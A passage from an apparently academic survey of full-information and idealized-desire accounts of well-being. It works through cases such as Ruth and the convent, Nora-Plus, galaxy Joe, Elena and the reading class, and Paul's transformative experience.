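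The demand that Nora fails to meet is already indirect. As Shemmer reports it, Rosati requires that Nora feel some pull on learning that she would want tact under ideal conditions or, in a milder version, that she care about this fact. Rosati does not require that tact itself attract Nora.

### Whether it matters that she is someone else

Nora might explain her indifference by saying that the empathetic woman isn't really her. Rosati considers this reply but doesn't rely on it much. She concedes that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense. According to Shemmer, Rosati thinks the advisor can have authority as long as its standpoint addresses the worries that made people want a wider view.

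This is a large concession, and its effect varies from person to person. Ruth wants an advisor because she can't tell what forty years of silence would be like. Ruth-Plus knows, so Ruth has a reason to listen to her even if some theory of personal identity counts them as two people. Nora may have no such concern for Nora-Plus to address. She has one if she has sometimes suspected that other people get something out of friendship that she doesn't, but not if she has only ever wanted to know how to make her friends less touchy.

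The concession does not remove a further worry of Rosati's. Making someone fully informed changes her so much that nobody can be sure she won't acquire traits she would find repugnant. An advisor who has lived every life open to Ruth has presumably lived some cruel ones, and may have developed a taste for cruelty or a weary contempt for everybody. If so, Ruth would not want her advice, however well informed the advisor was.

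One could require that the advisor have no repugnant traits, but then someone has to decide which traits are repugnant. Ruth's present standards are the obvious choice. They would rule out the cruelty, but they would also protect whatever blind spots she has now. Nora, for example, may think sympathy is soppy and find soppiness repugnant, in which case her own standards would exclude the capacity her advisor needs. Beaulieu's proposal to count a person's ideals among her motives helps someone who already wishes she were kinder, but it doesn't help Nora if she is pleased with herself as she is.

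The concession also raises the question of why the advisor should be a version of Ruth at all. Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, asks this about theories of reasons for action, which have the same structure. If the advisor is qualified because she knows everything and reasons perfectly, any impartial observer with the same qualifications would do. But then it is unclear in what sense the reasons come from the agent's own desires. A similar problem arises for accounts of a person's good. Full-information accounts were attractive because they tied Ruth's good to Ruth. To keep that tie, the advisor has to be Ruth in more than name, which means sharing many of her limitations.

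According to Sušnik, Bernard Williams accepted something like this. Williams thought that statements about what someone has reason to do should convey something special about that person, and that problems of this type could always arise as long as the imagined, improved agent differed at all from the actual one. He therefore refused to picture the improved agent as ideal. Defenders of full-information accounts can't fully agree with him, because if the two agents didn't differ at all, nothing would correct the thirsty woman's desire for the glass of bleach.

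### Two-tier internalism

In a paper of 1996, Rosati tried to state exactly what connection must hold between a person and her good. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, gives a clear account of the result, which Rosati called two-tier internalism. It uses two sets of conditions. Ordinary optimal conditions are the ones most people are in most of the time. They exclude only what obviously distorts judgment, such as sleep, drink, delusion, intense emotion or clinical depression. Ideally authoritative conditions are those in which a person's judgments about her good could not go wrong. Something is good for a person only if:

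- under ideally authoritative conditions, considering her actual situation as if she were about to enter it, she would want her actual self to choose the thing; and
- under ordinary optimal conditions, she cares about what she would want under the ideal ones.

A case from the philosopher Robert Johnson, which Sušnik retells, suggests why the second requirement mentions ordinary optimal conditions. A man wakes up believing that he is James Bond. His advisor would want him to see a doctor, but the advice can't move him because he can't recognize that anything is wrong with him. It would be absurd to conclude that treatment isn't good for him. Rosati can ask what he cares about when he isn't deluded. That reply doesn't help with Nora, who is sober, calm and sane and still doesn't care what Nora-Plus wants.

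The structure shows where a full-information account is vulnerable. If ideal conditions are just full information and faultless reasoning, the account meets the first requirement by definition. But it doesn't guarantee the second, because whether people care about their fully informed wants depends on what people are like.

Hawkins thinks no theory of well-being could guarantee that what is best for a person connects with what she now cares about. She imagines Martha, an artist with recurrent depression who rightly suspects that the depression feeds her art. Medication would end the depression and slightly alter her personality. She could then have healthy relationships and succeed at other things, but her art would be much worse. Even if the medicated life is the best one open to her, Martha might know every descriptive fact about it, on one of her good days, and feel no inclination to choose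 it, particularly if she can't identify with the woman she would become. Two-tier internalism implies that the medicated life can be best for her only if her ideal self would want it and she now cares what that self would want. Hawkins sees no reason to reject a theory of well-being for failing to guarantee that these conditions are met.

Hawkins's main argument is about who decides which conditions are authoritative. Martha would defer to herself under some set of improved conditions. So would Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil, but Maud's idea of improved conditions, which might include a lot of fasting, is probably different from Martha's. The two-tier link holds only if a single set of conditions reveals the truth about everyone's good and everyone accepts it as authoritative. Hawkins argues that no set of conditions meets both requirements, since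 many sane people give authority to judgments made without full information or even irrationally. She also doubts that any set meets even the first requirement.

Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, attacks the demand itself. He considers Rosati's case for internalism the most comprehensive, but concludes that none of her five independent arguments succeeds. He agrees with her that two-tier internalism is the best way to formulate the idea, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. For example, if pleasure is good for everyone, as hedonism holds, two-tier internalism requires that everyone would want it under ideal conditions and that everyone, under ordinary conditions, cares about what she would want under ideal ones. Maud's case alone makes it hard to believe that everyone meets both requirements.

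Someone who accepts two-tier internalism could draw the opposite conclusion, that the existing theories are all wrong. That is a lot to accept for a principle whose appeal comes mostly from cases like that of Ann, a miserable woman whose job and family do nothing for her. Much weaker principles explain what is wrong in such cases.

If Sarch is right, Rosati's argument against Nora-Plus loses its first premise, internalism. This helps defenders of full-information accounts less than one might expect, because they relied on the same premise when they objected that objective-list theories call things good for people who don't care about them at all. Rosati pointed out that this objection also applies to Nora, who doesn't care at all about her advisor. A defender who drops internalism can say that tact is good for Nora anyway, but an objective-list theorist can likewise say that Ann's job is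 good for her. The defender would need another reason to prefer a full-information account, such as Sobel's argument that an informed desire is more truly a desire for the thing in question.

Railton's wording seems to allow a reply, but nearly any theory of value could use it. He asked only that a person's good attract her "if he were rational and aware", and a rational and aware Nora might well like tact. But becoming aware in this case includes acquiring a capacity for sympathy. If the condition allows that much change, an objective-list theorist who expects people to come round to friendship and knowledge once they understand them can also meet it.

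### Whether a person's good has to resonate with her

Much of the later debate is about how to state a weaker version of the connection. Philosophers now usually call it the resonance constraint, meaning that something is good for a person only if it resonates with her.

Hawkins proposes a version that separates goods a person already has from goods she could have. Her example is Samia, who writes for a newspaper. Writing gives Samia no pleasure, it leaves her depressed and drained, and she sees no value in it. It is just the job she has. It is very hard to believe that writing is good for her in itself at present. Hawkins first infers that something can be good for a person at a time only if she has some positive response to it at that time. This is too strict, because a marriage can be good for someone while she is thinking about her tax return, so a continuing positive attitude that regularly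 shows itself in feeling or thought will also do. To allow for people who don't know about some good thing that has happened to them, she adds a clause about what they would feel. The final version says that something is a basic, intrinsic good for a person at a time only if:

- when she is aware of it, she has a positive response to it or a continuing positive engagement with it; or
- when she is unaware of it, she would have had a positive response if she had been aware.

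Hawkins requires no link between a person's present motives and the goods she could have but doesn't. People who seek their good and get it will respond to it, but they may not want to seek it. Maria, for example, has the talent to become an excellent writer but hates the first years of training. Persevering is a good choice for her because the goods come later. A severely depressed man whose family is trying to get him into treatment has reason to go, and they have reason to help him. But Hawkins accepts that while he can't respond to their love at all, it doesn't benefit him in itself. Some readers will find this hard to accept, but she replies that it is part of what makes depression so bad.

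This makes Nora's shrug a much weaker objection. Close friendship has to engage Nora once she has it, when she may have changed, even if it doesn't attract her today. The same goes for Ruth and the convent. On this view, Nora's present indifference to what Nora-Plus wants is no evidence that Nora-Plus is wrong.

It also isn't evidence that Nora-Plus is right. Hawkins's condition is only necessary, and many transformations would satisfy it. If somebody brainwashed Ruth into adoring the convent, she would respond to it very positively. A test applied only after the change can't distinguish someone who has come to appreciate something from someone the process has altered until she likes it.

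Others doubt that "resonance" names one thing. In *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, Alwood (2023) distinguishes at least four claims that go by that name: that a person's good must fit her, that it must not alienate her, that it must not leave her emotionally cold, and that it must have her own authority behind it. He argues that everyone should reject the claim about alienation. His example is John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John agrees that some of his ordinary desires are satisfied but insists that this does nothing for him. A theorist who identifies well-being with satisfied desires has to say that John benefits and has systematically false beliefs about it. John is then alienated from his good, even though the theory was supposed to make this impossible.

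A desire theorist can answer that John isn't *completely* alienated, because he at least wants the things he gets. Alwood grants this but points out that a hedonist can give the same answer, since it is just as hard to be completely alienated from one's own pleasure. Willem van der Deijl reaches a similar conclusion in *Can desire-satisfaction alienate our good?*. He argues that desire theories violate the alienation constraint if it is broad, and that a version narrow enough for them to meet permits a lot of alienation. Some objective forms of hedonism also meet that narrower version.

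John is alienated in belief because he wants the things but denies that they matter, whereas Nora can't see their appeal. The claim about being left cold fits her case best and has won more support. Fanciullo's modest reading of Railton's remark is a version of this claim, and he argues that it rules out several well-known theories. But the claim concerns what people feel about the goods in their lives, so it gives no special standing to what an advisor wants.

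*The Power of Belief* defends the view that something resonates with a person if she merely believes that it is good for her. An objectivist can then say that anyone who was fully informed and reasoned well would form true beliefs about her well-being, so her real good would resonate with her under those conditions. Objectivists can therefore also appeal to the fully informed self, but on their view this self discovers what is good for her, whereas on a full-information account there is nothing to discover until she has formed her wants. In *A robust hybrid theory of well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2020) give resonance a role in a partly objective theory without requiring every benefit to resonate. This is a striking position for Sobel, who has done much to defend subjective accounts of well-being.

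On balance, this work has weakened the alienation objection as Rosati stated it, since few of these writers would accept that Nora's good must appeal to her through what she now cares about. It has weakened the argument for full-information accounts by about as much, because resonance no longer clearly favours them over hedonism or the more careful objective-list theories. Defenders of these accounts still need to answer the practical question that Ruth asked at the start.

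### What the advisor would be going by

One answer is that Ruth-Plus will want what suits Ruth because she is a fuller version of Ruth. Shemmer argues that the advice version of the account isn't entitled to assume this.

He starts with a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. This wish reflects the man's own goals and is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. The same is true of an advisor whose goals differ from the actual self's. If a fully informed man wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, we should conclude that he has a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer, not that hard work is good for his actual self. Under the account, the advisor is supposed to begin from his own desires and adjust them to another person's circumstances out of good will, but there is no standard for the adjustment.

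The natural ways to specify what the advisor should want for the actual self presuppose what the account is meant to explain. One is that he should want whatever he wants for himself, except what the actual self wouldn't enjoy enough to justify the price. This rightly excludes fine wine, but only by using pleasure as a measure of how well someone is doing. Another is to stipulate that the advisor is benevolent, since otherwise he may want anything for the actual self. But being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her well-being, so the account would circularly define well-being as what someone who aims at well-being would want.

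A defender might try to describe the advisor's concern for Ruth without mentioning well-being, for instance by saying that Ruth-Plus feels towards Ruth as people usually feel towards their own futures. But people treat their futures in very different ways, including with neglect and harshness, and selecting the right sort of concern looks like selecting benevolence again. This circularity is less of a problem for someone who uses the advisor only as evidence, since she can consult a kind and knowledgeable friend about her well-being without defining well-being as what the friend would say.

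Shemmer suggests that advice has to be justifiable. Ruth need not be able to follow the justification herself, but someone she has good reason to trust must in principle be able to understand and accept it. Otherwise, he says, the advice is an imposition. He imagines an advisor who goes through a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. The convert would now find it desirable for his actual self to follow, but this would be unreasonable from the actual self's standpoint, even if he knows that the convert would like him to. Ruth-Plus may be in this situation after her years in the convent. If the facts left her free to believe or not, and she came to believe, Ruth may reasonably decline to become a nun even though Ruth-Plus wants her to.

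This would protect Ruth from much strange advice. Shemmer thinks it gives the only coherent and determinate reading of Railton's view, but also that what it picks out falls short of what people ordinarily mean by well-being. A person's good might well include things she could not reasonably be asked to pursue in her current situation.

Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, offers some reassurance about how far an advisor could stray from the actual agent. Writing about reasons for action, she argues that an advisor is "too caught up" in the agent's psychology to give reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's motives. She uses a well-known case in which a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and badly wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands, but a perfectly rational advisor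 would tell the actual player to leave the court and calm down, knowing that her temper and lack of self-control would lead her to hit her opponent if she went near her.

Tubert then says that the advisor can correct only those desires that rest on others, as a desire to catch the number 5 bus rests on a desire to go to the beach and a belief about where the bus goes. Some desires rest on nothing further. Someone may just wake up wanting to be at the beach, and since no reasoning supports that desire, no error in reasoning can discredit it. The advisor has to hold such desires fixed as part of the agent's circumstances, along with what the agent is capable of doing.

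An advisor bound in this way would treat Nora fairly well. Nora-Plus would accept that Nora doesn't feel for her friends but does like having company on Saturdays, and might advise her to count to ten before commenting on anyone's marriage. Nora could see the point of that advice, so Rosati's objection would have little force.

The drawback is that full information can no longer do much to change a person's ends. If the labourer's lack of interest in mathematics rests on nothing else, his advisor has to leave it alone, however much joy she has found in proving theorems. If Ruth has no wish for a religious life, the forty years that Ruth-Plus spent in the convent affect her advice only where they bear on something else Ruth already wants. Tubert can accept this because her subject is what people have reason to do given the motives they have. But a full-information account of well-being was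 supposed to allow that someone's deepest wants might be too narrow for her own good, and an advisor tied more closely to the actual person can tell her less about whether they are.

### Better off dead

In Sobel's 1994 paper, Ruth-Plus, the fully informed version of Ruth, is used to a mind without limits. She may see Ruth's muddled, forgetful life much as Ruth would see a future with severe brain damage, and think that Ruth would be better off dead. If what Ruth-Plus wants determines what is good for Ruth, then death would be good for a healthy young woman who is enjoying herself.

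The usual formulations invite this reaction because the advisor imagines taking the actual person's place, which for Ruth-Plus would mean giving up nearly everything she has.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, has replied that the objection depends on judging losses from a reference point. A bank balance that looks like ruin to someone who had ten times as much last week looks like good luck to someone who had nothing. Ruth's life looks terrible to Ruth-Plus because it would be a step down for her, but Ruth has lost nothing because she was never in Ruth-Plus's position.

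The reply seems right about the most natural way of reaching the verdict. Even if Ruth-Plus isn't grieving over a loss and simply knows of wonderful things that Ruth can't appreciate, that would make Ruth's life worse than some other life, but not worse than no life at all, which is what "better off dead" implies.

But a defender has to explain why Ruth-Plus would judge from Ruth's reference point rather than her own. The definition of a fully informed self allows her to feel a loss keenly, since doing so involves no mistake about the facts and no failure to fit means to ends. The defender could add a rule that the advisor must assess Ruth's life from Ruth's reference point. The rule is sensible, but it is one of the standards for adjusting wants to another person's situation that Shemmer said the account was missing.

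### Galaxy Joe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that philosophers pass too quickly over how strange a fully informed self would be. An ordinary human with a few adjustments could not hold all the relevant information, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy and computes as efficiently as physics allows. He is troubled because he doesn't expect to understand galaxy Joe. It doesn't trouble him that galaxy Joe might not be him, since some looser psychological continuity might be enough.

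Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce around among tiny, mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something for which human beings have no concept. When Carlsmith asks what is good about it, Galaxy Joe can say only that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. It probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he can see for himself what is good about that. Galaxy Joe gravely assures him that choosing the puppies would be an enormous mistake.

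By stipulation, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. So galaxy Joe may see something precious that Carlsmith can't, or the process may have wrecked his values, and he would say the same things just as sincerely either way. Shemmer's test doesn't help here, because galaxy Joe can't justify his advice to Carlsmith or to anyone Carlsmith has ordinary grounds to trust. The advice has no connection to anything Carlsmith now cares about, apart from where it comes from.

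The same doubt arises with much smaller changes. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If she reads it, she will think that it opened her eyes, and if she doesn't, she can go on thinking of it as a kind of brainwashing. It is unclear whether her fully informed self should have read it. Or suppose that people who spend time in a bliss machine regularly come out believing that nothing else is worth as much. They may have developed an addiction that they happen to endorse, or they may have found out how good the experience is. Lewis's imaginative acquaintance seems to require time in the machine, since that is how one finds out what the experience is like.

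People often distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and one test Carlsmith considers for doing so is whether the method would have worked whatever its message. An orator who could talk his audience into anything gives them no reason to trust what he has talked them into. Yet people grow attached to their home towns and families through processes that would have attached them just as firmly to others, and few regard those attachments as corrupt. The test also misses cases like the novel, which may convert its readers precisely because of what it says.

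Ordinary beliefs can be checked against independent facts. If an orator convinces a crowd that two and two make five, arithmetic shows that he misled them. On the evidential use of idealized judgment, a person's good could provide a similar check, and galaxy Joe would be right or wrong about it even if Carlsmith couldn't tell which. On the constitutive use, there is no such fact to appeal to until somebody has settled which changes count as improvements. Galaxy Joe can't settle that by approving of the changes that made him, since the egoist who has finished the novel approves of it too.

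## Accounts that ask for less than full information

Galaxy Joe's advice is hard to trust because Joe had to change so much before he could give it. Several philosophers keep the idea that a person's good depends on what she wants, but require a smaller change in her, or none. The less she has to change, the easier it is to see why her wants should count, but the harder it is to explain how she could be wrong about her own good.

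### What a person is able to know

Norlin compares theories of this kind to a standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of viewer under certain conditions. Likewise, on these theories, something is good for a person if it would look good to her under certain conditions, which the theorist has to choose. Requiring full information is an extreme choice, and Norlin points out that Rosati's two objections apply only to theories that make it.

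Rosati's "ordinary optimal conditions" require only that a person be calm and aware of the available information. She did not offer them as a definition of anyone's good, but if we used them as one, clear liquids would be good for Lonnie, the queasy traveller, because he would want them if he were calm and a doctor had told him that he was dehydrated. This doesn't require anyone to live through thousands of lives, and the man whose wants count is still recognizably Lonnie.

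The difficulty is what counts as available. If the nearest doctor is two hundred miles away, Lonnie has no way to learn that he is dehydrated, and the account implies that milk is good for him, even though it would make him just as ill as before. Norlin's own suggestion avoids this by letting "full information" mean everything the person is *capable* of knowing. Lonnie can understand that he is dehydrated whether or not anyone is around to tell him.

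It is less clear what Nora is capable of knowing. At present she can't know what it is like to feel for the friends she offends, but she might after some years of effort. If the standard includes what she could learn by changing that much, her good again depends on the wants of the empathetic stranger, which didn't move her. If it includes only what she can take in as she is now, her obtuseness helps determine what is good for her. Norlin thinks that once a theorist has decided whether a person's good is relative to her own viewpoint, choosing between full and limited information is mostly "a matter of working out the details", but in Nora's case those details determine whether tact is good for her.

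A limited standard also seems to give up the best reason for idealizing, that informed desires are for the options as they really are. Ruth at nineteen is calm and well read, but whether she wants the convent still depends partly on how she imagines it. The full-information account may have the same problem, however. As Sobel points out, it is hard to see how anyone could have a perfect forecast even of all her possible first kisses. If a perfect forecast is impossible, a theorist who settles for the best one Ruth could manage gives up less than it first appears.

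Tiberius (1997), in *Full Information and Ideal Deliberation*, asks what standards govern good deliberation about decisions people actually face, such as whether to marry, whether to go to graduate school or law school, and whether to take in parents who need care. This question differs from what makes a life good, and it favours modest standards, because a standard for deliberating is of little use unless a deliberator can follow it. A woman deciding whether to take in her mother can talk to the doctor, have her mother to stay for a month, and ask friends who have taken in a parent, but she can't consult a version of herself who has lived out both futures.

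Standards of this sort don't involve a second self, so neither objection undermines them. But they don't specify what a person's good is. The woman may deliberate impeccably and still make a choice that turns out badly for her, and something other than the quality of her deliberation has to explain why.

### Going back to actual desires

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends the view that a person's well-being consists in getting what she actually desires, which most of this debate has abandoned. He identifies and rejects two arguments for moving to informed desires. The first is that some desires rest on false beliefs, and the second is that some desires are missing only because the person lacks true beliefs.

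He deals with mistaken desires by counting only underived ones, which don't depend on any other desire. The thirsty woman's underived desire is to quench her thirst, and drinking bleach would not satisfy it. So the facts affect whether she gets what she wants, but we don't have to ask what she *would* want if she knew them.

Donald Hubin holds a similar view about reasons for action. As Sobel explains it, Hubin takes a person's disappointment on getting what she thought she wanted as a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. Enoch objects that a theorist who counts only some actual desires must justify the restriction, just as someone who idealizes must justify idealizing. The restriction seems easy to justify in the case of the bleach, since the woman wanted the glass only for what it would do for her. Hubin's interpretation is harder to accept when someone has wanted a thing for its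 own sake for years.

*A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (Lemaire 2016) describes such a person. A young man is enthusiastic about everything to do with philosophy and longs to be a philosopher. He badly misunderstands what the career involves and gets annoyed when anyone tries to explain it. If he could consider it properly, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist instead, which doesn't appeal to him now. His mistake is not about the means to some further end, so it is far from obvious that his desire for the career is derived.

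On Sobel's view, activism is good for this man and philosophy is not. Dorsey agrees that philosophy is not good for him but denies that activism is, because he thinks that idealization can play two roles in a theory and that most subjectivists (who hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her) have given it the wrong one. As Lemaire sets out the view, something is good for a person only if she actually values it, and idealization is used to explain what valuing is. She values a thing only if she would favour it after fully considering the ways it might be, and would still favour it once her attitudes had been made minimally coherent. Dorsey requires coherence because it can be unclear what someone values when her attitudes conflict. On Lemaire's reading, she must also favour the thing now.

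Dorsey's view avoids much of the alienation objection, since nothing becomes good for Nora merely because a more sympathetic Nora would want it. The perspective-loss objection is harder to avoid. Ruth's task is easier because she can consider the convent without ranking it against every other life, but to consider it fully she must still appreciate what forty years there could be like. The view also implies that neither career is good for the young man, which is a bleak result for someone so enthusiastic.

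Lemaire thinks that philosophy *is* good for the young man. On Lemaire's view, something is good for a person if and only if she now has the right sort of favourable attitude towards it, however badly informed she is. He accepts the familiar requirement that a person's good must matter to her, and adds that whatever matters to her must count as part of her good. Otherwise, he says, we could not explain what is wrong with treating the young man's enthusiasm as if it counted for nothing.

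He also doubts that a good should be judged from a single, ideally informed viewpoint. Part of the pleasure of learning about wine is being surprised by what one likes and losing one's taste for what one liked at first. Similarly, some of what is good about a new friendship depends on the friends not yet knowing each other well, so assessing it as if they already knew everything about each other would mean assessing something else.

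The point about friendship is convincing, but it doesn't quite support the conclusion about philosophy. Lemaire describes a man who enjoys thinking about the career, gets excited when he discusses the subject, and likes to picture himself as a philosopher. All of that can be good for him now even if the job would make him miserable. Respecting someone's plans also doesn't seem to require believing that they would benefit him, since people often help a friend move to a city they expect her to hate.

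Unlike Murphy, Lemaire allows that a person's deepest actual desires can be criticized with respect to her well-being. They may conflict, so that she can't satisfy them all, or rest on a misunderstanding that will lead to disappointment. A former addict's craving makes the drug good for him to some extent, but he would be better off without the craving. The young man's desires will change too. If he will stop wanting the career once he has it, it won't be good for him later, and his friends may have reason to arrange for him to see what the job is like.

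Others who do without idealization count the attitudes a person has when she gets a thing. Heathwood required in 2005 that she desire it at the time she gets it, so fame that someone wants today does him no good if it arrives tomorrow, when he no longer cares. Eden Lin, who argued in 2019 that subjectivists need not idealize, looks at the attitudes a person has in the same possible life in which she gets the thing. Pineapple can then be good for someone who has no desire for it now, because he likes it in the life in which he eats it. This neatly answers the argument from missing desires without an advisor, and nobody has to hold two outlooks at once, because the person whose attitudes count is the one living the life.

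Removing the judge solves the problem of how one mind could know both lives, but the theorist still has to explain what makes one life's satisfactions larger than the other's. Suppose that Ruth would want the convent if she were in it and the stage if she were on it. If the theorist compares the two lives by strength of desire, a fervent nun has the advantage over a moderately keen actress, as she did under Noggle's proposal to rank preferences by strength.

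### Advice that she could accept

Shemmer keeps the advisor but restricts it to advice that it could justify. He reaches this restriction by asking what exactly a fully informed self would want the actual person to want. In his example, a man who dislikes bitter lemonade is about to drink a glass of it, thinking that it is gin. There are four possible readings:

- The advisor simply wants him to want not to drink it. But then it wants a desire to vanish for no reason that he could see, and it would be unreasonable to wish such a break in his psychology on him.
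- The advisor imagines that he has all the information it has. He then becomes the fully informed self, and the account can no longer separate his good from the advisor's.
- The advisor imagines telling him what it wants him to want. This gives him a reason to change his mind, but the advisor still lacks a standard for what to want for him.
- The advisor may want him to want only what it would be rational for him to adopt on being told, so the desire has to pass Shemmer's test of justifiability.

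The fourth reading works well for the lemonade, because the man could have someone test the glass. Shemmer argues that it works badly for anything the advisor has learned only through experience. Suppose the man has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and his advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. This preference doesn't bear on any goal the man already has. Appealing to the pleasure he would get from vanilla would make the account circular, as it did with the fine wine.

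Advice may not be legitimate even when it appeals to a goal the man already has. If the advisor reports that mango gives exactly the delight the man once got from a favourite ice cream and would like to feel again, nobody can check that the two feelings are the same. An advisor's tastes also keep changing, because each moment of life adds to its experience, so advice based on them would have to change too. Shemmer concludes that legitimate advice can draw only on the desires the man has or should have and on publicly available information about how to satisfy them.

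This restriction keeps the advisor from being much of a stranger. It also means that it hardly matters whether the advisor could compare how different lives feel, because it may not use the result. But the restricted account conflicts with the ordinary idea of well-being in two cases that Shemmer uses to test it. In the first, a man in the mood for an action film goes to a perfectly good Bond film and has a terrible time, though he would have loved a drama. Most people would say that the drama would have been better for him, but no information he could have had beforehand would have justified wanting it. In a more extreme case, a bigot's fully informed self spends two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man and loses his prejudices. The bigot can only suppose that the isolation drove his informed self insane. According to Shemmer, we must either give up the analysis or revise our intuitions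 about cases like these.

Shemmer may be too strict about experience. Someone who has agreed with a friend about forty films has good public evidence that he will dislike what she disliked, even though neither can inspect the other's feelings. If she walks out of the Bond film and he wants to enjoy his evening, he has a reason to see something else. Shemmer would object that this brings pleasure back in, but that wish is one of the man's actual desires. The bigot is a more serious problem for the account, because he distrusts everybody whose experience could correct him.

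### Choosing which advisor to heed

Carlsmith drops the requirement that the advisor have any authority. His hypothetical selves are candidate advisors, and the person has to choose which of them to listen to and how much. The person can still make ordinary mistakes about how to get what they already value.

Carlsmith raises a puzzle about someone who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, she should do whatever she would do in her current position. But she would try to do what she should, so she has to ask again what that is. She can end the regress by deciding, but her theory gives her no basis for the decision. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to create her values rather than discover them.

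Carlsmith sometimes consults an imaginary "ghost" version of himself, which can travel anywhere in space and time with unlimited patience but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary. He trusts it less if it makes copies of itself, builds a civilization and gradually becomes incomprehensible. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, however ideal the process that would produce it.

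This makes both objections fairly easy to accommodate. Even if no advisor can compare the convent with the stage perfectly, Ruth can listen to one who knows a good deal about both, and she can ignore any who seem alien. But she presumably wants to choose *well*, and it isn't clear what that would mean if her choice helps to create the standard. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such choices avoid being arbitrary.

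### A woman who has stopped wanting to read

Imagine Elena's parents took her out of school at seven, as families in her village did with all their daughters. She minded at first. By forty she has arranged her life around being unable to read, and she no longer wants to learn. A free evening class opens nearby. If she took it, she would come to love novels and be very glad she had gone.

If Elena is merely misinformed, nearly every account in this group can explain why the class would be good for her. She may badly want to know what is in her sister's letters but wrongly think that the class costs money or that learning takes ten years. Murphy can say that the class would get her something she already wants. Shemmer's advisor can justify it to her with facts that anyone can check.

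Now suppose that a neighbour reads Elena the letters, that she knows all about the class, and that she would mainly gain a pleasure she has never had and doesn't miss. Ordinary optimal conditions no longer help, because she is already calm and knows all she can without learning to read. Murphy's theory gives her no reason to go for the sake of the novels, and on Lemaire's reading of Dorsey they are not good for her, since she doesn't care about them now. For Shemmer's advisor, the novels are like the vanilla ice cream. Norlin's standard can do better, since Elena is capable of finding out what reading is like, but only if the standard includes knowledge she could get by becoming a reader. Carlsmith can invite her to listen to the Elena who reads. If she would rather not, he has no ground for calling that a mistake, even though years without reading helped to form her preference.

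In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (Lemaire 2020), Lemaire takes this as a reason not to idealize, though many philosophers would draw the opposite conclusion. He argues that erasing or replacing the wants that people have adapted to oppression is a mistake, and that a theory without idealization can still explain why their well-being should not be restricted to satisfying those wants. His earlier paper suggests how this could work for Elena. Her present wants count, but she could acquire others whose satisfaction would make her life go better. Lin and Heathwood can also say that the novels would be good for her, because she would want them while reading them.

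These are the most promising replies, but they depend heavily on how we add up satisfied desires. Suppose Elena now wants ten things and has nine of them, but as a reader she would want thirty and have eighteen. She would have more of the things she wants as a reader, but a smaller share of them. Lemaire says both that it is better to have more desires fulfilled and that we can assess a set of desires by how easy it is to fulfil, and here those considerations conflict. If the share matters, adapting to hardship can look like an excellent strategy. If the number matters, we could improve Elena's life by giving her a hundred trivial cravings and the means to satisfy them. Most people would say that novels add more to her life than the cravings would, but that is a judgment about what is worth wanting, and these theories were meant to avoid such judgments.

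Elena could find out a good deal without settling any of this. A sensible friend would probably tell her to try the class for a few weeks and stop if she disliked it. Ruth cannot do the same, because she could not learn from a few weeks in a convent what forty years there are like.

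## Whether a life must be lived before it can be judged

Sobel's argument against Ruth's advisor assumes that nobody can accurately judge certain lives without experiencing them. If that is false, Ruth-Plus can judge life in the convent and life on the stage from descriptions, and it doesn't matter whether living one life would affect how she experienced the next.

People who find the assumption obvious may have any of three claims in mind:

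1. Living a life gives someone knowledge of it that no description could give her.
2. She needs this knowledge to rank the life against others.
3. The ranking she makes while living the life is the right one.

Sobel's argument requires that experience teach something special and that the lesson matter for ranking lives. It may also require that the view from inside a life have some authority. He objected that Ruth-Plus would look back on the convent from a standpoint unlike a nun's, but this is a defect only if the nun's standpoint is better for judging the convent.

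### What a description leaves out

Paul's 2014 book makes the best-known case that experience teaches what descriptions can't, and *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) summarizes it. In one example, Dracula comes to a woman at midnight and gives her a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire. She has toured castles in Romania and talked to his minions, who love their new lives. A friend who is already a vampire admits that drinking blood used to disgust him, and tells her that she will understand the value of being a vampire only once she is one. She knows as much about it as any human could, but she doesn't know what it would be like.

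Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it is new in kind to a person and she can learn what it is like only by having it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or her idea of who she is. A transformative experience is both epistemically and personally transformative. Having a first child, joining the military and emigrating can all be transformative experiences.

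To explain why descriptions fail, she starts with colour. Nobody can convey a light blue sky to someone who has never seen colour, because the description works only for people who have had the right sort of experience. She thinks the same is true of being in love or being a parent. These experiences mix sensation with emotion, belief and desire, and nobody can separate the parts and describe them one by one.

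Bykvist (2015), in a review of the book, sets out the argument that follows from this. In outline:

1. The woman wants to choose by subjective value, meaning the value for her of what each future would be like to live.
2. She can know that value only if she knows what the future would be like.
3. She can know what it would be like only if she has already had experiences of that kind.
4. No human has had a vampire's experiences.
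5. So she can't compare the two futures and choose rationally between them on this basis.

Paul's argument is limited to subjective value. She allows that someone could rationally refuse Dracula's offer because vampires do terrible things. She also suggests that one can choose rationally by asking whether one wants to *discover* what the new life is like. This question helps when comparing a new life with carrying on as before. It would help Ruth less, because the convent and the stage are both new to her and she would discover something either way.

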